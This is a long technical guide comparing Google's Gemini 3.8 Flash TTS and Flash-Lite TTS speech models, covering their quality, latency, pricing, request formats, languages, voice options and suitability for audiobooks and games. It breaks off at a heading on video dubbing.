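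Google DeepMind reports major improvements in long recordings since Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, but its table has no score specifically for long recordings. The closest measure is human-like variation across turns, on which 3.8 Flash TTS scores 4.58 and 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS scores 4.51. These scores are weak evidence for choosing the more expensive model to read an audiobook.

The evidence on acting is also limited. The style-tag score covers one direction at a time, but an actor may have to move from a joke to grief within a paragraph. Artificial Analysis avoids strongly stylised voices in its Provider Voice Arena, so its ratings mostly reflect ordinary reading. Hume AI's July tests of audiobook narration, stand-up comedy and sports commentary are closer to the uses Google intends, but Google DeepMind's table has no results from them for the 3.8 models.

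Staff at Scenario, a company that resells access to both models, made 30 clips for *Gemini TTS: The Essentials* (2026) and thought that vocal tags, such as a laugh or a sigh, land "a little lighter" on Flash-Lite TTS. They recommend Flash TTS for characters, emotion and narration, and Flash-Lite TTS for phone menus, announcements and other practical speech.

Flash-Lite TTS still handled a scene in which a frightened child on a ghost train whimpers, gasps, shrieks and finally giggles. Both models read the words correctly in all 14 regional language settings that Scenario tried. Flash TTS made mistakes too. In a fantasy scene, a transcriber heard the invented name "Brannock" as "Brennok".

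Scenario's tests are useful because they involve actual performances, but they were informal. The published examples use different scripts for the two models, so readers can't compare the same performance. Scenario also sells both models. Its service has no style field, which sets the delivery of a whole turn. With clear directions in that field, the difference between the models could be smaller or larger than Scenario found.

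A publisher can run a better test by having both models read the same 40-minute chapter, which costs about 90 cents in total until the end of December. An editor who doesn't know which recording is which can then listen for a changing voice, wrong names and flat dialogue. One editor won't detect a preference as slight as 54% to 46%, which takes about 700 votes to tell apart from chance, but a difference that small would hardly matter to a listener.

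## How quickly speech arrives

Google presents Flash-Lite TTS as the fast model, but published figures comparing its speed with Flash TTS's are hard to find. Speed matters much more to a telephone service, whose callers are waiting for an answer, than to an audiobook publisher.

### Three measures of speed

Time to first audio is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of sound. It matters most in phone calls, because the caller hears silence until the audio starts.

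Generation speed is the length of a recording divided by the time a model takes to make it. A model that makes 12 seconds of speech in 3 seconds works at four times playback speed. On a phone call, anything comfortably above playback speed is enough, since the caller can't listen any faster. If the model is slower than playback speed, the caller hears gaps.

A publisher cares about the time to a finished file, which for a long recording depends almost entirely on generation speed. At four times playback speed, a 40-minute chapter takes 10 minutes to generate, so an extra second before the first sound makes no practical difference.

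Artificial Analysis defines time to first audio more strictly, counting any silence at the start of the recording as part of the delay. If the first piece of audio arrives after 100 milliseconds (ms) but begins with 250 ms of silence, the result is 350 ms. This is closer to what a caller experiences, because a caller can't distinguish silence in the recording from a wait for the audio to arrive.

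The company measures generation speed in characters of text per second. If English is read aloud at 15 characters a second, a model that converts 60 characters a second generates speech roughly four times as fast as it plays back.

### Streaming a 12-second reply

Streaming means sending audio in pieces while the model is still generating the rest. With either Google model, a streamed request works like this:

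1. The developer's program sends the complete text and the choice of voice, and asks for a stream.
2. The model starts generating speech.
3. Google's servers send the audio in pieces, as raw 24 kHz sound (24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second).
4. The program plays the first piece while later ones arrive, and joins them end to end.

Raw audio has no file header, the label that describes a sound file's contents, so the program can join the pieces directly. Without streaming, Google's servers return one complete sound file with a header once the model has finished.

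Suppose an assistant's reply lasts 12 seconds. Assume that the first piece of audio arrives after half a second and that the model then works at four times playback speed. These are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of either model:

| Time after the request | Streamed | One complete file |
|---|---|---|
| Caller hears the first sound | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Program has all the audio | 3.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
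| Reply ends | 12.5 seconds | 15.5 seconds |

Streaming saves the caller three seconds of silence, although the model takes just as long to generate the reply. The saving grows with the length of the reply. For a one-minute reply, the caller would wait 15.5 seconds for a complete file but still only half a second for a stream to start.

If the model generated audio at only 0.8 times playback speed, the 12-second reply would take 15 seconds. A program that played each piece immediately would run out of audio several times. Holding back the first piece for three seconds would prevent the gaps, but the caller would then hear nothing for 3.5 seconds.

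Streaming has no benefit for a publisher producing an audiobook chapter for release next month, and a complete file is simpler to save. Streaming is useful for an app that reads news articles aloud, as it is for a telephone service, because the user is waiting after pressing play.

### Published measurements

Google's descriptions contain no speed figures. The developer guide calls Flash-Lite TTS a "fast, cost-efficient workhorse", and Google DeepMind describes both models as "impressively fast". Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, reports that Flash-Lite TTS is optimized for cost and speed but also gives no measurements.

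The cheaper model may well be faster, since a model that needs less computation usually costs less to run and finishes sooner. But the price doesn't show how large any difference is, or whether a caller would notice it.

Artificial Analysis is the best source for a fair comparison. Once a day, it sends each model 12 texts of 20 to 700 characters, after a warm-up request that doesn't count. All models receive the same texts in the same order, and the main result is an average over seven days. Data on time to first audio is available for 25 of the 29 models compared. The spread of results matters to an operator as well as the average, because a service that usually answers quickly can still keep some callers waiting. The test doesn't measure stalls after the first piece of audio.

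The fastest generator in that comparison was Polly Neural, an older set of voices from Amazon, at 1,148 characters a second. That is about 77 times playback speed, which would be useful for converting a large archive but wouldn't help a caller, who listens at playback speed.

One developer, Willison (2026), published a timing for Flash TTS in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*. On the day of release, the model took about 20 seconds to generate a 78-second conversation between two speakers, a rate of 3.9 times playback speed. At that rate, a 40-minute chapter would take about 10 minutes. A 10-hour audiobook would take a little over two and a half hours if the publisher sent one chapter at a time, and less if it sent several at once.

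This is a single approximate timing, and Willison doesn't give the region or the time to first audio. It suggests that Flash TTS can generate speech fast enough for a phone call, but it doesn't show how soon the caller would hear the first word. There seems to be no matching test of Flash-Lite TTS.

Developers have more experience with the previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, and some of it is discouraging. In *3.1 flash TTS preview streaming latency*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds for the first audio of a short sentence with their own API key, but less than two seconds for the same text with the default key in Google AI Studio. An API key identifies the customer's account, so the model itself was probably not the cause. The customer suspected that Google was short of capacity. The delay with the customer's own key later fell below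 two seconds, but only for a day.

The customer also noticed that the pieces of audio arrived almost together after a long silence, as if the model had generated the whole sentence before Google sent any of it. A stream like that is no better for a caller than a complete file. This behavior might explain why Spokes Wiki's *Best Text-to-Speech Models in 2026* lists the older model as having no streaming, while Syftly's *Lowest latency text-to-speech API* says it can stream.

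Google may have given the 3.8 models more capacity than Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which was a preview. But if waits still vary between two and 20 seconds, that variation would be larger than any likely difference between Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS. The customer also found that Google's newer method of sending requests, the Interactions API, was much slower than the older one. Google's examples for the 3.8 models use the newer method, so it would be worth timing both methods.

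Some rivals have published figures well below a second. Syftly reports these from Coval, a company that tests voice agents, which measured them in May 2026:

| Model | Median time to first audio |
|---|---|
| Cartesia Sonic 3 or 3.5 | 188 ms |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 or Eleven v3 | 264 ms |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | 313 ms |

Coval gives no figures for Google's models. The "less than two seconds" in the forum thread could mean anything up to about ten times Cartesia's median, so it doesn't show how even the older Google model compares with these rivals. Syftly doesn't say which region the tests were run in, and a server on another continent can easily add 100 ms or more.

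Companies' own figures tend to be lower than independent ones. Spokes Wiki, which summarises a survey by the news site MarkTechPost, gives about 82 ms for Cartesia Sonic 3.5, less than half Coval's median. It also lists Inworld's two Realtime models as responding within 130 ms and 250 ms, respectively, in 90% of cases. These numbers probably come from the companies, so a buyer shouldn't compare them directly with Coval's.

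An operator can compare the speed of Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS for less than 50 cents. At the introductory price, 100 replies of 12 seconds each cost about 27 cents with Flash TTS and 18 cents with Flash-Lite TTS. Google Cloud provides sample code for the older 2.5 models that records the time to first audio, the time to completion and the length of the recording, and a developer could adapt it. The test should use the operator's own account and the region where the service will run, and it should include the busiest hours. The sample code ignores any silence at the start of the audio, so the developer should add the length of that silence to the time to first audio.

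### The delay in a voice agent cascade

Text-to-speech is the last step in a voice agent cascade, so its delay adds to those of speech recognition and the language model. Before the language model can start, the assistant has to decide that the caller has finished speaking, usually by waiting for a short silence. People in conversation typically answer each other within about a fifth of a second, and a silence of more than a second on the phone starts to feel awkward.

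Google advises developers to split long replies into shorter stretches of speech, called turns, and to make a separate speech request for each turn as the language model's text arrives. A three-sentence reply, for example, can become three turns.

Splitting a reply into several requests helps because the speech model needs the complete text of a request before it can begin. Even when a program sends text to the 2.5 models in pieces through Google Cloud, they start generating speech only after the program signals that it has sent everything. If the whole reply is one request, the caller hears nothing until the language model has finished writing it.

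The 12-second reply from earlier is about 180 characters, or 45 text tokens. Suppose it consists of three equal sentences, and assume these delays:

- 0.4 seconds to detect that the caller has finished and complete the transcript
- 0.4 seconds before the language model starts writing
- 0.2 seconds for the language model to write each sentence
- 0.5 seconds to the first audio, then generation at four times playback speed, as before

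With one streamed request per sentence, the caller waits 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5 seconds. The other arrangements take longer:

| Caller's wait for the first sound | Streamed audio | Complete files |
|---|---|---|
| One request per sentence | 1.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| One request for the whole reply | 1.9 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

For a reply this short, streaming saves more time than splitting the text into sentences, but splitting matters more as replies get longer. The language model would need about three seconds to write a one-minute answer, so the caller would wait 4.3 seconds with a single streamed request. With one request per sentence, the wait would still be 1.5 seconds.

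Later sentences add no further silence, because the assistant can prepare each one while the previous one plays. This doesn't work if the pieces are too short. The word "Yes" lasts less than half a second, so under these assumptions it would end before the next piece of audio arrived. Separate requests may also make the intonation less smooth between pieces, so a full sentence is a sensible minimum.

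Google seems to want to improve vocal delivery as well as speed. Its guide recommends shorter turns as an alternative to "stronger style prompts", and tells developers not to send a long character description with every turn.

Changing the speech model can noticeably change the total delay. Optimize Smart, a consultant's blog, describes an assistant whose estimated delay fell by 250 ms, from 1,070–1,250 ms to 820–1,000 ms, after it switched to ElevenLabs Flash V2 and kept the same language model. The assistant's cost rose by 2.5 cents a minute, from 8.9 to 11.4 cents.

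The choice of language model can affect the delay much more. In *High TTFT (~2s) with Gemini Flash vs ~150ms on Groq*, another thread on Google's forum, the voice AI company Vachan AI posted two log entries from spring 2026. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash took 2.18 seconds to produce its first token, while Qwen3 32B, running on the company Groq's servers, took 0.16 seconds. These are single requests to different models, so they don't show typical speeds. But if Flash-Lite TTS turned out to start 0.2 seconds sooner than Flash TTS, an operator whose language model took 2.18 seconds would save about ten times as much time by switching to one that took 0.16 seconds.

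## One request format for both models

A developer can switch a program from Flash TTS to Flash-Lite TTS by changing only the model name in the request, because both models use the same fields and the same rules for writing directions. The result may be worse, since Flash-Lite TTS supports fewer languages and may handle difficult dialogue less well. A request written for the Gemini API may need changes before it works on Google Cloud.

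### The parts of a request

Suppose a publisher wants a frightened child in a story to whisper two sentences, with a gasp between them. The request could contain:

| Part | In this example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | gemini-3.8-flash-tts, or gemini-3.8-flash-lite-tts for the cheaper model | Which model speaks |
| Script | "I checked the attic. There's someone up there!" | The words to read aloud |
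| Vocal tag | The word "gasp" in angle brackets, between the two sentences | A sound or pause at that point |
| Style field | "whispered, frightened" | The delivery of the whole turn |
| Voice | Leda, a ready-made voice that Google calls "youthful" | Who seems to be speaking |
| Output format | WAV | The type of sound file |

Both models read the script word for word, so they will presumably read out any page number left in the manuscript. Google recommends capital letters for stressing a word, so an editor may want to remove the capitals that some novels use for the first few words of a chapter.

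The style field applies to a whole turn. If a character's mood changes halfway through a speech, the developer splits the speech into two turns and gives each its own style. Google advises developers to try an empty style field first, and to add a short phrase such as "casual, friendly" only where a turn needs it. Long character descriptions, which worked with earlier models, are now the most common cause of voice drift, where a voice changes from one recording to the next. Instructions to keep the voice steady make drift worse. To change age, gender or a permanent accent, developers should pick another voice instead of using the style field.

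Google recommends more than 30 vocal tags, including a cough, a yawn and two lengths of pause. It advises against tags for sounds that don't come from a person, such as applause or thuds, so a producer would have to add the sound of a slamming door in an audio editor.

For a scene with two speakers, the developer labels each turn with the speaker's name and assigns a voice to each name. Putting vertical bars around a few words, such as "oh really?", makes the other person say them while the first speaker continues. Developers can use the same marks to make two people talk over each other at length, but Google says this works best with Flash TTS.

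By default, an ordinary request returns a WAV file with 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Each measurement takes two bytes, so an hour of audio takes about 173 MB. Both models can also directly produce two more compact formats that telephone systems often use: mu-law in North America and Japan, and A-law in Europe. At 8,000 one-byte measurements per second, a telephone recording takes a sixth of the space.

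The Gemini API's list of formats doesn't include MP3, so a publisher that needs MP3 files has to convert the audio. Programs written for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS may also need to change, because that model returned raw audio without a file header and many programs added one. If they still do so with a 3.8 model, the file will have two headers.

### Switching models on Google Cloud

Changing one field probably switches models on Google Cloud too, but the request format can differ because Google Cloud offers its speech models through two APIs. Google Cloud's instructions for the older 2.5 models describe the Vertex AI API as an easy move for people who already use the models in AI Studio. The Cloud Text-to-Speech API, which also serves Google's older voices, has its own format, with separate fields for the text and the directions, and the model's name among the voice settings.

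A developer who moves from the Gemini API to the Cloud Text-to-Speech API therefore has to rebuild each request once. After that, switching between models should again take one change. This is an inference from the 2.5 models, so a company should test a request on each 3.8 model before relying on it.

Switching between the 2.5 models sometimes took more than changing the model name. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite TTS accepted only one speaker, so a developer couldn't send it a dialogue written for Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS without changing the request. On the Gemini API, both 3.8 models accept two speakers. Availability also varied by region. The Cloud Text-to-Speech API offered the two 2.5 Flash models in its Canadian region but not the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS. If Google Cloud also offers the 3.8 models in different regions, a bank that has to keep its data in one country might be able to use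 only one of them.

### Languages

The language table in Google's guide has 132 entries for Flash TTS and 103 for Flash-Lite TTS, slightly more than the 130 and 101 that Wallstreetcn reported at launch. Some languages appear twice because they use two scripts. Flash TTS supports every entry listed for Flash-Lite TTS.

The 29 entries that only Flash TTS covers don't follow an obvious pattern:

| Region | Flash TTS only | Both models |
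|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Swedish, Finnish | Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic |
| Baltic countries | Lithuanian | Latvian, Estonian |
| Southeast Asia | Thai, Burmese | Vietnamese, Khmer, Lao, Indonesian |
| Africa | Swahili, Somali, Igbo, Tigrinya | Hausa, Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Lingala |

A company that records announcements for Nordic airports could use Flash-Lite TTS for Danish and Norwegian, but would need the more expensive Flash TTS for Swedish and Finnish, even for simple announcements.

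Both models detect the language of the script automatically, but Google doesn't explain what Flash-Lite TTS does with a language it doesn't support. Given Swedish text, for example, it might return an error, or it might produce bad speech that the developer still pays for. It is safer for the developer's program to check the language first and send any text Flash-Lite TTS doesn't support to Flash TTS.

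Neither model's language list includes Ukrainian or Urdu, although Google Cloud lists both for the 2.5 models and treats Ukrainian as ready for production. The table may be incomplete, but a customer who uses an older model for Ukrainian should test the new ones before switching. Google Cloud also lists Thai for the 2.5 models, but in the 3.8 generation only the more expensive model has it on its list, so a customer who needs Thai has to choose that one.

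### Ready-made voices

Google has 30 featured voices, such as Kore ("firm") and Puck ("upbeat"), which were also available with its earlier speech models. Loupia (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8* that the selection has since grown from 30 voices to more than 2,000.

Google gives inconsistent figures for the library's size. The developer guide mentions "hundreds" of additional voices, while Google DeepMind advertises "over a thousand" in one place and "thousands" in another. On the day of release, Willison's test page loaded 2,089 voices from Google's servers, so the larger figures are right, and "hundreds" is probably either out of date or very cautious.

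Developers can filter Google's voice library by language, region, accent, gender, pitch, type of character and intended use. A publisher could filter for low-pitched British female voices that suit audiobooks, then search the descriptions for "warm". The chosen voice's identifier goes in the request field that would otherwise hold a name such as "Kore" or "Puck".

### Designed voices

A customer who designs a voice receives a sample recording and an identifier to use in later requests.

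Google's pages disagree about which model offers voice design. *Create Voice*, an instruction page from Opper, which resells access to many firms' AI models, helps to explain why. It specifies Flash TTS for designing a voice, but the resulting voice also works with Flash-Lite TTS. A games studio can therefore design a dragon's voice with Flash TTS and use Flash-Lite TTS for most of the dragon's lines at the lower price.

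According to Opper, however, the same voice does not work with the models it offers through Vertex AI. A studio that plans to move to Google Cloud should check whether it can recreate its voices there before recording much of a game, because the same description may well produce a different voice the second time.

Each time a user designs a voice, Opper charges for the sample as it would for ordinary Flash TTS speech and saves the voice. It limits each organisation to 20 saved voices. Google allows 200 stored voices per project on the Gemini API, including replicated ones. A game with 300 characters would need library voices for some of them, or a second project.

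Google deletes a stored voice after a year without use. A publisher that releases one book in a series every two years could therefore lose the narrator's voice before the sequel. Generating any speech with the voice restarts the year, so a single sentence every few months is enough to keep it.

### Replicated voices

Voice replication has stricter rules because it copies a real person's voice. The consent check should stop someone from copying a politician's voice from a speech, unless they can convincingly fake the consent recording.

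The customer can store the copy under the same limits as a designed voice, or keep a key from Google that expires after seven days. The key suits a short job, such as dubbing one video, but an audiobook with months of corrections needs a stored voice.

Google recommends Flash-Lite TTS for "reliable voice replication". Both models take the voice's identifier in the same field, so a replicated voice probably works with either model, as a designed voice does.

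Two kinds of marking help people trace the audio. Constantin reports that Google adds SynthID, a watermark in the sound itself, to every clip from its Gemini audio models. Clips with replicated voices also carry C2PA content credentials, a signed record of where a file came from. These credentials are easier to lose than a watermark because they are stored alongside the sound. A producer who converts the file or edits it into a longer recording may remove them without noticing.

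Google blocks replication in Europe and some other places, including Texas and Illinois. Those two states are probably included because they have laws on collecting biometric data such as voiceprints. The reported restrictions concern replication, so a French publisher could still choose a library voice or design one, but it could not use Google's service to extend a well-known narrator's recordings, even with the narrator's consent.

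These rules make it harder for a customer to leave Google, because other companies' services won't accept a Google voice identifier. They aren't a reason to prefer one of the two models over the other.

### Limits on one request

For English read at an ordinary pace, a request reaches the 8K text token limit before the audio limit of about 43 minutes. It reaches the audio limit first only if the reading is slower than about 12.5 characters a second or has many long pauses.

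The previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, had the same text limit, but its audio limit was the tighter of the two. It allowed 11 minutes of audio, less than a third of the time needed to read that much text aloud.

Google Cloud's limits may be tighter. For the 2.5 models, the Cloud Text-to-Speech API accepts at most 4,000 bytes of text per request. An English letter takes one byte, so that is less than four and a half minutes of speech, and a half-hour chapter needs seven requests. A Hindi character takes three bytes, which reduces the limit to about 1,300 characters. The API also cuts off audio after about 655 seconds, which matches the older models' limit of 16,384 tokens at 25 tokens a second. Google Cloud will presumably raise the audio limit for the 3.8 models, but it has less reason to change the text limit.

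One dialogue request can include only two speakers, and both must use ready-made voices. Google's software classes library voices as "prebuilt", so they probably qualify, as the 30 featured voices do. To add a third character or use a designed or replicated voice, the developer has to generate each turn separately and join the recordings. Speakers in separate recordings can't react to each other, and a producer who wants an interruption has to overlap the recordings by hand.

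### Combining the two models

Because the requests are the same, a developer can use both models in one recording. A publisher might have Flash-Lite TTS read most of a book and give the hardest passages to Flash TTS:

1. The program divides the script into passages, ideally at scene breaks or changes of speaker.
2. It sends every passage to Flash-Lite TTS with the same voice and asks for raw audio.
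3. An editor listens and marks the passages that sound flat or wrong.
4. The program sends the marked passages again, with only the model's name changed.
5. It replaces the old versions and joins everything in the order of the script.

Raw audio simplifies the last step because it has no headers to remove. Each WAV file begins with a 44-byte header that contains the file's length. If a program joined these files without removing the headers, some players would stop after the first piece and others might play each later header as a tiny click.

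The cost depends on when the publisher chooses the passages. Let s be the share of the finished audio that comes from Flash TTS. If the program can choose a model for each passage in advance, it generates everything once. At the standard prices, which apply from January, the cost of an hour of audio is:

$1.08 × (1 − s) + $1.62 × s = $1.08 + $0.54s

In the five steps above, though, the publisher also pays for the Flash-Lite TTS drafts that it throws away. An hour then costs $1.08 for the complete draft plus $1.62 for each hour remade, or $1.08 + $1.62s. For 1,000 hours of finished audio, without the cent or so an hour for text:

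| Share from Flash TTS | Model chosen in advance | Everything drafted on Flash-Lite TTS first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,134 | $1,242 |
| 20% | $1,188 | $1,404 |
| 33.3% | $1,260 | $1,620 |
| 50% | $1,350 | $1,890 |

Flash TTS alone would cost $1,620. If 20% of the work needs Flash TTS, choosing the model in advance saves $432, and drafting everything with Flash-Lite first saves $216. If an editor rejects more than a third of the drafts, using Flash TTS from the start would have cost the publisher less.

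That comparison assumes Flash TTS gets everything right the first time. If an editor also had to replace a fifth of Flash TTS's recordings, using that model alone would cost $1,944, and drafting on Flash-Lite TTS would save $540. The method therefore saves the most when the two models fail about equally often, but then the publisher has little reason to use Flash TTS for the repairs.

The savings are small next to the cost of people's time. A thousand hours is 100 audiobooks of 10 hours each, so choosing in advance saves $4.32 a book. An editor paid $30 an hour would use up that saving in under nine minutes of marking passages, so combining the models saves money mainly when software chooses between them.

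In many cases, a program could choose between the models with simple rules. It could use Flash TTS for languages that Flash-Lite TTS lacks, for overlapping dialogue, and for passages with several vocal tags, and use Flash-Lite TTS for everything else. Google recommends Flash TTS in those three cases, and also for difficult pronunciations and regional dialects. A language model could also pick out emotional scenes, but the publisher would have to pay for that too.

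### Whether listeners would notice the join

Nobody seems to have published a listening test of audio that combines the two models. It is reasonable to expect a fairly close match, because Google trained both 3.8 models to follow the chosen voice's reference recording before anything else. Both also return the same type of audio by default, so their output can be joined without conversion.

Two models can follow the same recording and still differ in pitch, pace, loudness or background sound. Google recommends Flash TTS for long narration that needs steady "room tone", the faint background noise of a recording, which suggests that the background may vary more with Flash-Lite TTS. Such a change is easiest to hear mid-paragraph, where the speaker seems to move to another room between sentences. A producer can even out loudness with ordinary audio software, but a change in the character of the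 voice is much harder to fix.

A join at a chapter break is safer, because listeners expect a pause and can't compare the two sounds directly. A join at a change of speaker is safer still, because listeners expect the voices to differ. For example, if Flash-Lite TTS always reads the narrator and Flash TTS always reads the dragon, each character keeps one model throughout. In a scene with three characters, the developer already has to generate every turn separately, so using both models adds no joins.

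A publisher could test this for less than a dollar. It would make some two-minute clips that switch models halfway and others that join two separate recordings from Flash-Lite TTS. Listeners who didn't know which clips were which would mark any point where the voice seemed to change. The second group is needed because even one model may sound slightly different from one request to the next. If listeners noticed the joins equally often in both groups, the publisher could attribute them to splitting the text rather than changing models, and longer passages would help more than using one model throughout.

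## Which jobs suit which model

Flash TTS is the better first choice for audiobooks and acted dialogue, while Flash-Lite TTS is the better first choice for dubbing, telephone assistants and reading text aloud. Google describes their intended uses in much the same way. The price difference hardly matters for a recording made once, but it adds up for a service that generates speech all day.

### Google's advice

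In its developer guide, Google recommends Flash TTS for studio work, complex dialogue, scripts with many vocal tags, difficult pronunciations, regional or minority dialects, and long narration. It recommends Flash-Lite TTS for bulk production, voice agent cascades, read-aloud features, replicated voices, and everyday speech by one speaker in a major language.

The table compares this with Google's other descriptions and with the advice of Scenario, the reseller that tested both models. A dash means no recommendation.

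| Job | Google's guide | Google at launch, as reported by Constantin | Google DeepMind | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, long narration | Flash TTS | Flash TTS | – | Flash TTS |
| Games, dialogue | Flash TTS | Flash TTS | Flash TTS | Flash TTS |
| Podcasts | – | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Flash TTS |
| Video dubbing | – | Flash-Lite TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | – |
| Voice agents | Flash-Lite TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | – | Flash-Lite TTS |
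| Reading aloud | Flash-Lite TTS | – | – | Flash-Lite TTS |

The only disagreement is over podcasts, probably because they vary so widely. One presenter reading a script is everyday single-speaker speech, which suits Flash-Lite TTS, while two hosts who laugh and interrupt each other are closer to complex dialogue. Scenario's podcast example, made with Flash TTS, is the second kind, with one host explaining a medieval war over a bucket while the other interjects "no way".

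### Products that already use the models

Google uses Flash TTS in Gemini Notebook, the research assistant until recently called NotebookLM, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、自然な音声生成AIモデル「Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS/Flash-Lite TTS」発表* (2026). NotebookLM was best known for audio in which two synthetic hosts discuss a user's documents. Flash TTS would suit that feature, though Keverenge names only the product, not the feature.

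Google Vids uses Flash-Lite TTS, probably to generate voiceovers. Google Workspace's *New more expressive AI voiceovers in Google Vids, and 16 additional languages* (2026) describes the voiceovers Vids offered in April with the older Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. Users could choose from 30 voices in 24 languages and add an instruction such as "Read this like you're excited".

Outside Google, Scenario offers both models to its customers, but its published clips are its own demonstrations. Customer reports of results from the 3.8 models are harder to find.

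According to Google's *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities*, the audio company Wondercraft used the older 2.5 models to build two features, one for conversations between several speakers and one for adjusting pronunciation and intonation. Toonsutra used them for characters' voices and video advertisements. Google gave no figures for money saved or listeners gained. Flash TTS would be the likelier successor for this kind of work, but these examples don't show how either new model performs.

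### Audiobooks

An audiobook needs a voice that stays the same for hours, pronounces names correctly and acts well enough to keep a listener interested. Flash TTS is the sensible first choice for fiction. There is only weak evidence that it narrates better than Flash-Lite, but the extra cost is tiny compared with the cost of checking the recording.

Someone should listen to the whole audiobook before it goes on sale. If an editor costs $30 an hour, listening to a 10-hour book once costs $300, while using Flash TTS instead of Flash-Lite adds $5.40 at the standard price. Flash TTS recovers that $5.40 if its recording needs 11 fewer minutes of correction.

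The publisher should therefore have its editor compare the two models in a blind test. If the editor prefers Flash-Lite TTS, which is quite possible in English, the publisher has no reason to pay more for Flash TTS. Flash-Lite TTS also makes sense for a large catalogue of plain non-fiction that nobody will check in full, because with less checking to pay for, speech is a much larger part of the cost.

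With either model, production could go like this:

1. An editor makes a copy of the text for audio, removes page numbers and footnote marks, and decides what to do about tables and pictures.
2. The editor tests unusual names in short sentences and respells any that come out wrong.
3. The publisher picks one voice and uses the same identifier for the whole book. The style field stays empty or contains the same short phrase each time.
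4. A program splits the chapters into pieces, preferably at scene breaks, and generates the audio.
5. Speech recognition turns the audio back into text, and the program marks differences from the script.
6. The editor listens to everything and marks faults that the program missed.
7. The program generates the faulty passages again, and the editor puts the new versions in place.

Testing names first in 200 three-second sentences costs a total of 27 cents with Flash TTS at the standard price. Scenario recommends phonetic spelling for invented names. The publisher should choose a model before testing, because a spelling that works with Flash TTS may not work with Flash-Lite TTS.

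A 10-hour audiobook needs roughly 20 requests on the Gemini API, but would need 108 through Scenario, which accepts 5,000 characters at a time. More pieces mean more places where the voice can shift, so the editor should play the end of each piece and the start of the next back to back. Comparing each chapter's opening with that of chapter one would help catch a more gradual change.

Transcribing all 600 minutes would cost about $5.40 at the September price of Google's live speech recognition model. Comparing the transcript with the script should reveal skipped and repeated sentences. It will also flag some correctly read names as errors, and it won't detect a line read in the wrong tone.

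When Scenario tested a trailer script, Flash TTS or Flash-Lite TTS spoke the words "short pause" aloud on two takes in a row instead of pausing. Replacing the short-pause tag with the long-pause tag fixed this. Scenario measured two long pauses at 2.1 and 2.5 seconds, compared with about half a second between ordinary sentences, so an editor may want to trim them.

A model won't read a passage exactly the same way twice, so an editor who regenerates a 40-minute chapter to fix one name has to listen to all 40 minutes again. It is better to regenerate only the paragraph with the name and make the cuts in the pauses around it. A single word generated on its own is likely to sound out of place, because the model doesn't have the rest of the sentence as context.

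A publisher that wants sighs and laughs throughout a book could have a language model add the vocal tags, as Google Cloud suggested for the previous speech model. The language model might also edit the author's prose. To catch this, the publisher can strip out the tags and check that the remaining words match the original.

### Audiobook shops' rules

A publisher should check where it can sell an audiobook before generating it, because Audible, the largest shop, has the strictest rules. Authors and producers submit audiobooks to Audible, which Amazon owns, through a marketplace called ACX. ACX requires a human narrator "unless otherwise authorized", prohibits unauthorized text-to-speech, and tells authors not to pay a producer they suspect of using it.

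ACX also says that Audible is working to accept text-to-speech recordings made with other companies' tools, but gives no date. Until then, an audiobook made with either Google model needs specific permission. *ACX Rejection Checklist for AI-Narrated Audiobooks*, a guide from Narration Box, which sells AI narration, says Amazon and Audible allow synthetic voices through their own programmes, Virtual Voice and Voice Replica. A publisher can't assume that either programme would accept a finished recording from Flash TTS.

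Spotify is more open. Its *Digital voice narration* rules require the publisher to declare a synthetic narrator when uploading the book, and Spotify then adds a notice to the description. In 2025 the notice read "This audiobook is narrated by a digital voice" (Somers, 2025, *Spotify Adds More AI Audiobooks, As We Look At Their Payment Terms*). Spotify doesn't pass these books on to its referral partners, so the books may reach fewer listeners.

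Spotify accepts synthetic narration from providers that include Google Play Books and ElevenLabs. Its list is open-ended, so a publisher that uses the Gemini API directly should ask Spotify whether it accepts narration made that way. Spotify also lets publishers replace a synthetic narration with a human one later, so a small publisher could start with Flash TTS and hire a narrator if the book sells.

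Google Play has a programme for turning ebooks into audiobooks. According to Google's *[Beta] Auto-narrated audiobooks program policies*, the publisher chooses a narrator, edits the narration, and can sell the result on Google Play or download it to distribute elsewhere. The publisher must own the audiobook rights, which an author may have sold separately from the ebook rights. The policies don't name the speech model, so the programme isn't evidence that Google uses Flash TTS for books. The programme is still an easier route for a publisher with only a few titles and no programmer.

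### Games and drama

Flash TTS is best suited to games and radio drama, where characters have to gasp, sob, shout and change mood quickly, and listeners need to tell the voices apart. Its higher price matters little for lines a studio records in advance.

A game with 50,000 lines averaging four seconds has about 56 hours of speech. At the standard prices, that costs $90 with Flash TTS and $60 with Flash-Lite TTS. Even if the studio generates every line three times and keeps the best take, Flash TTS costs only $90 more than Flash-Lite TTS.

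In Scenario's wedding toast example, Flash TTS moved from nervous laughter to tears and back, and the voice sounded tearful in the words around the tags as well as in the sobs themselves. Scenario also ran its two-speaker scenes through software that identifies who is talking, which found exactly two voices in each scene and matched every turn to the right character.

Characters that improvise during play would need new speech for every player. If a million players each heard ten minutes of live conversation, Flash TTS would cost $90,000 more than Flash-Lite TTS at the standard prices. Replies would also have to start quickly. Flash-Lite TTS would be the better first choice for a talkative shopkeeper, and Scenario found that it had enough personality for that role.

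The most common mistake will probably be putting directions in the script. Scenario found that both parentheses such as "(whispering nervously)" and plain instructions such as "speak slowly and calmly" were read aloud as dialogue. The square-bracket tags from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had no effect, so the acting directions in an old script would be ignored without any error message.

Unsupported tags can also disrupt the tags that follow them. When Scenario added a "sniff" tag, which isn't on Google's list, the model read the later tags aloud too. A studio with thousands of lines can catch unsupported tags before paying for any audio by having a program check every tag against the list.

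### Video dubbing

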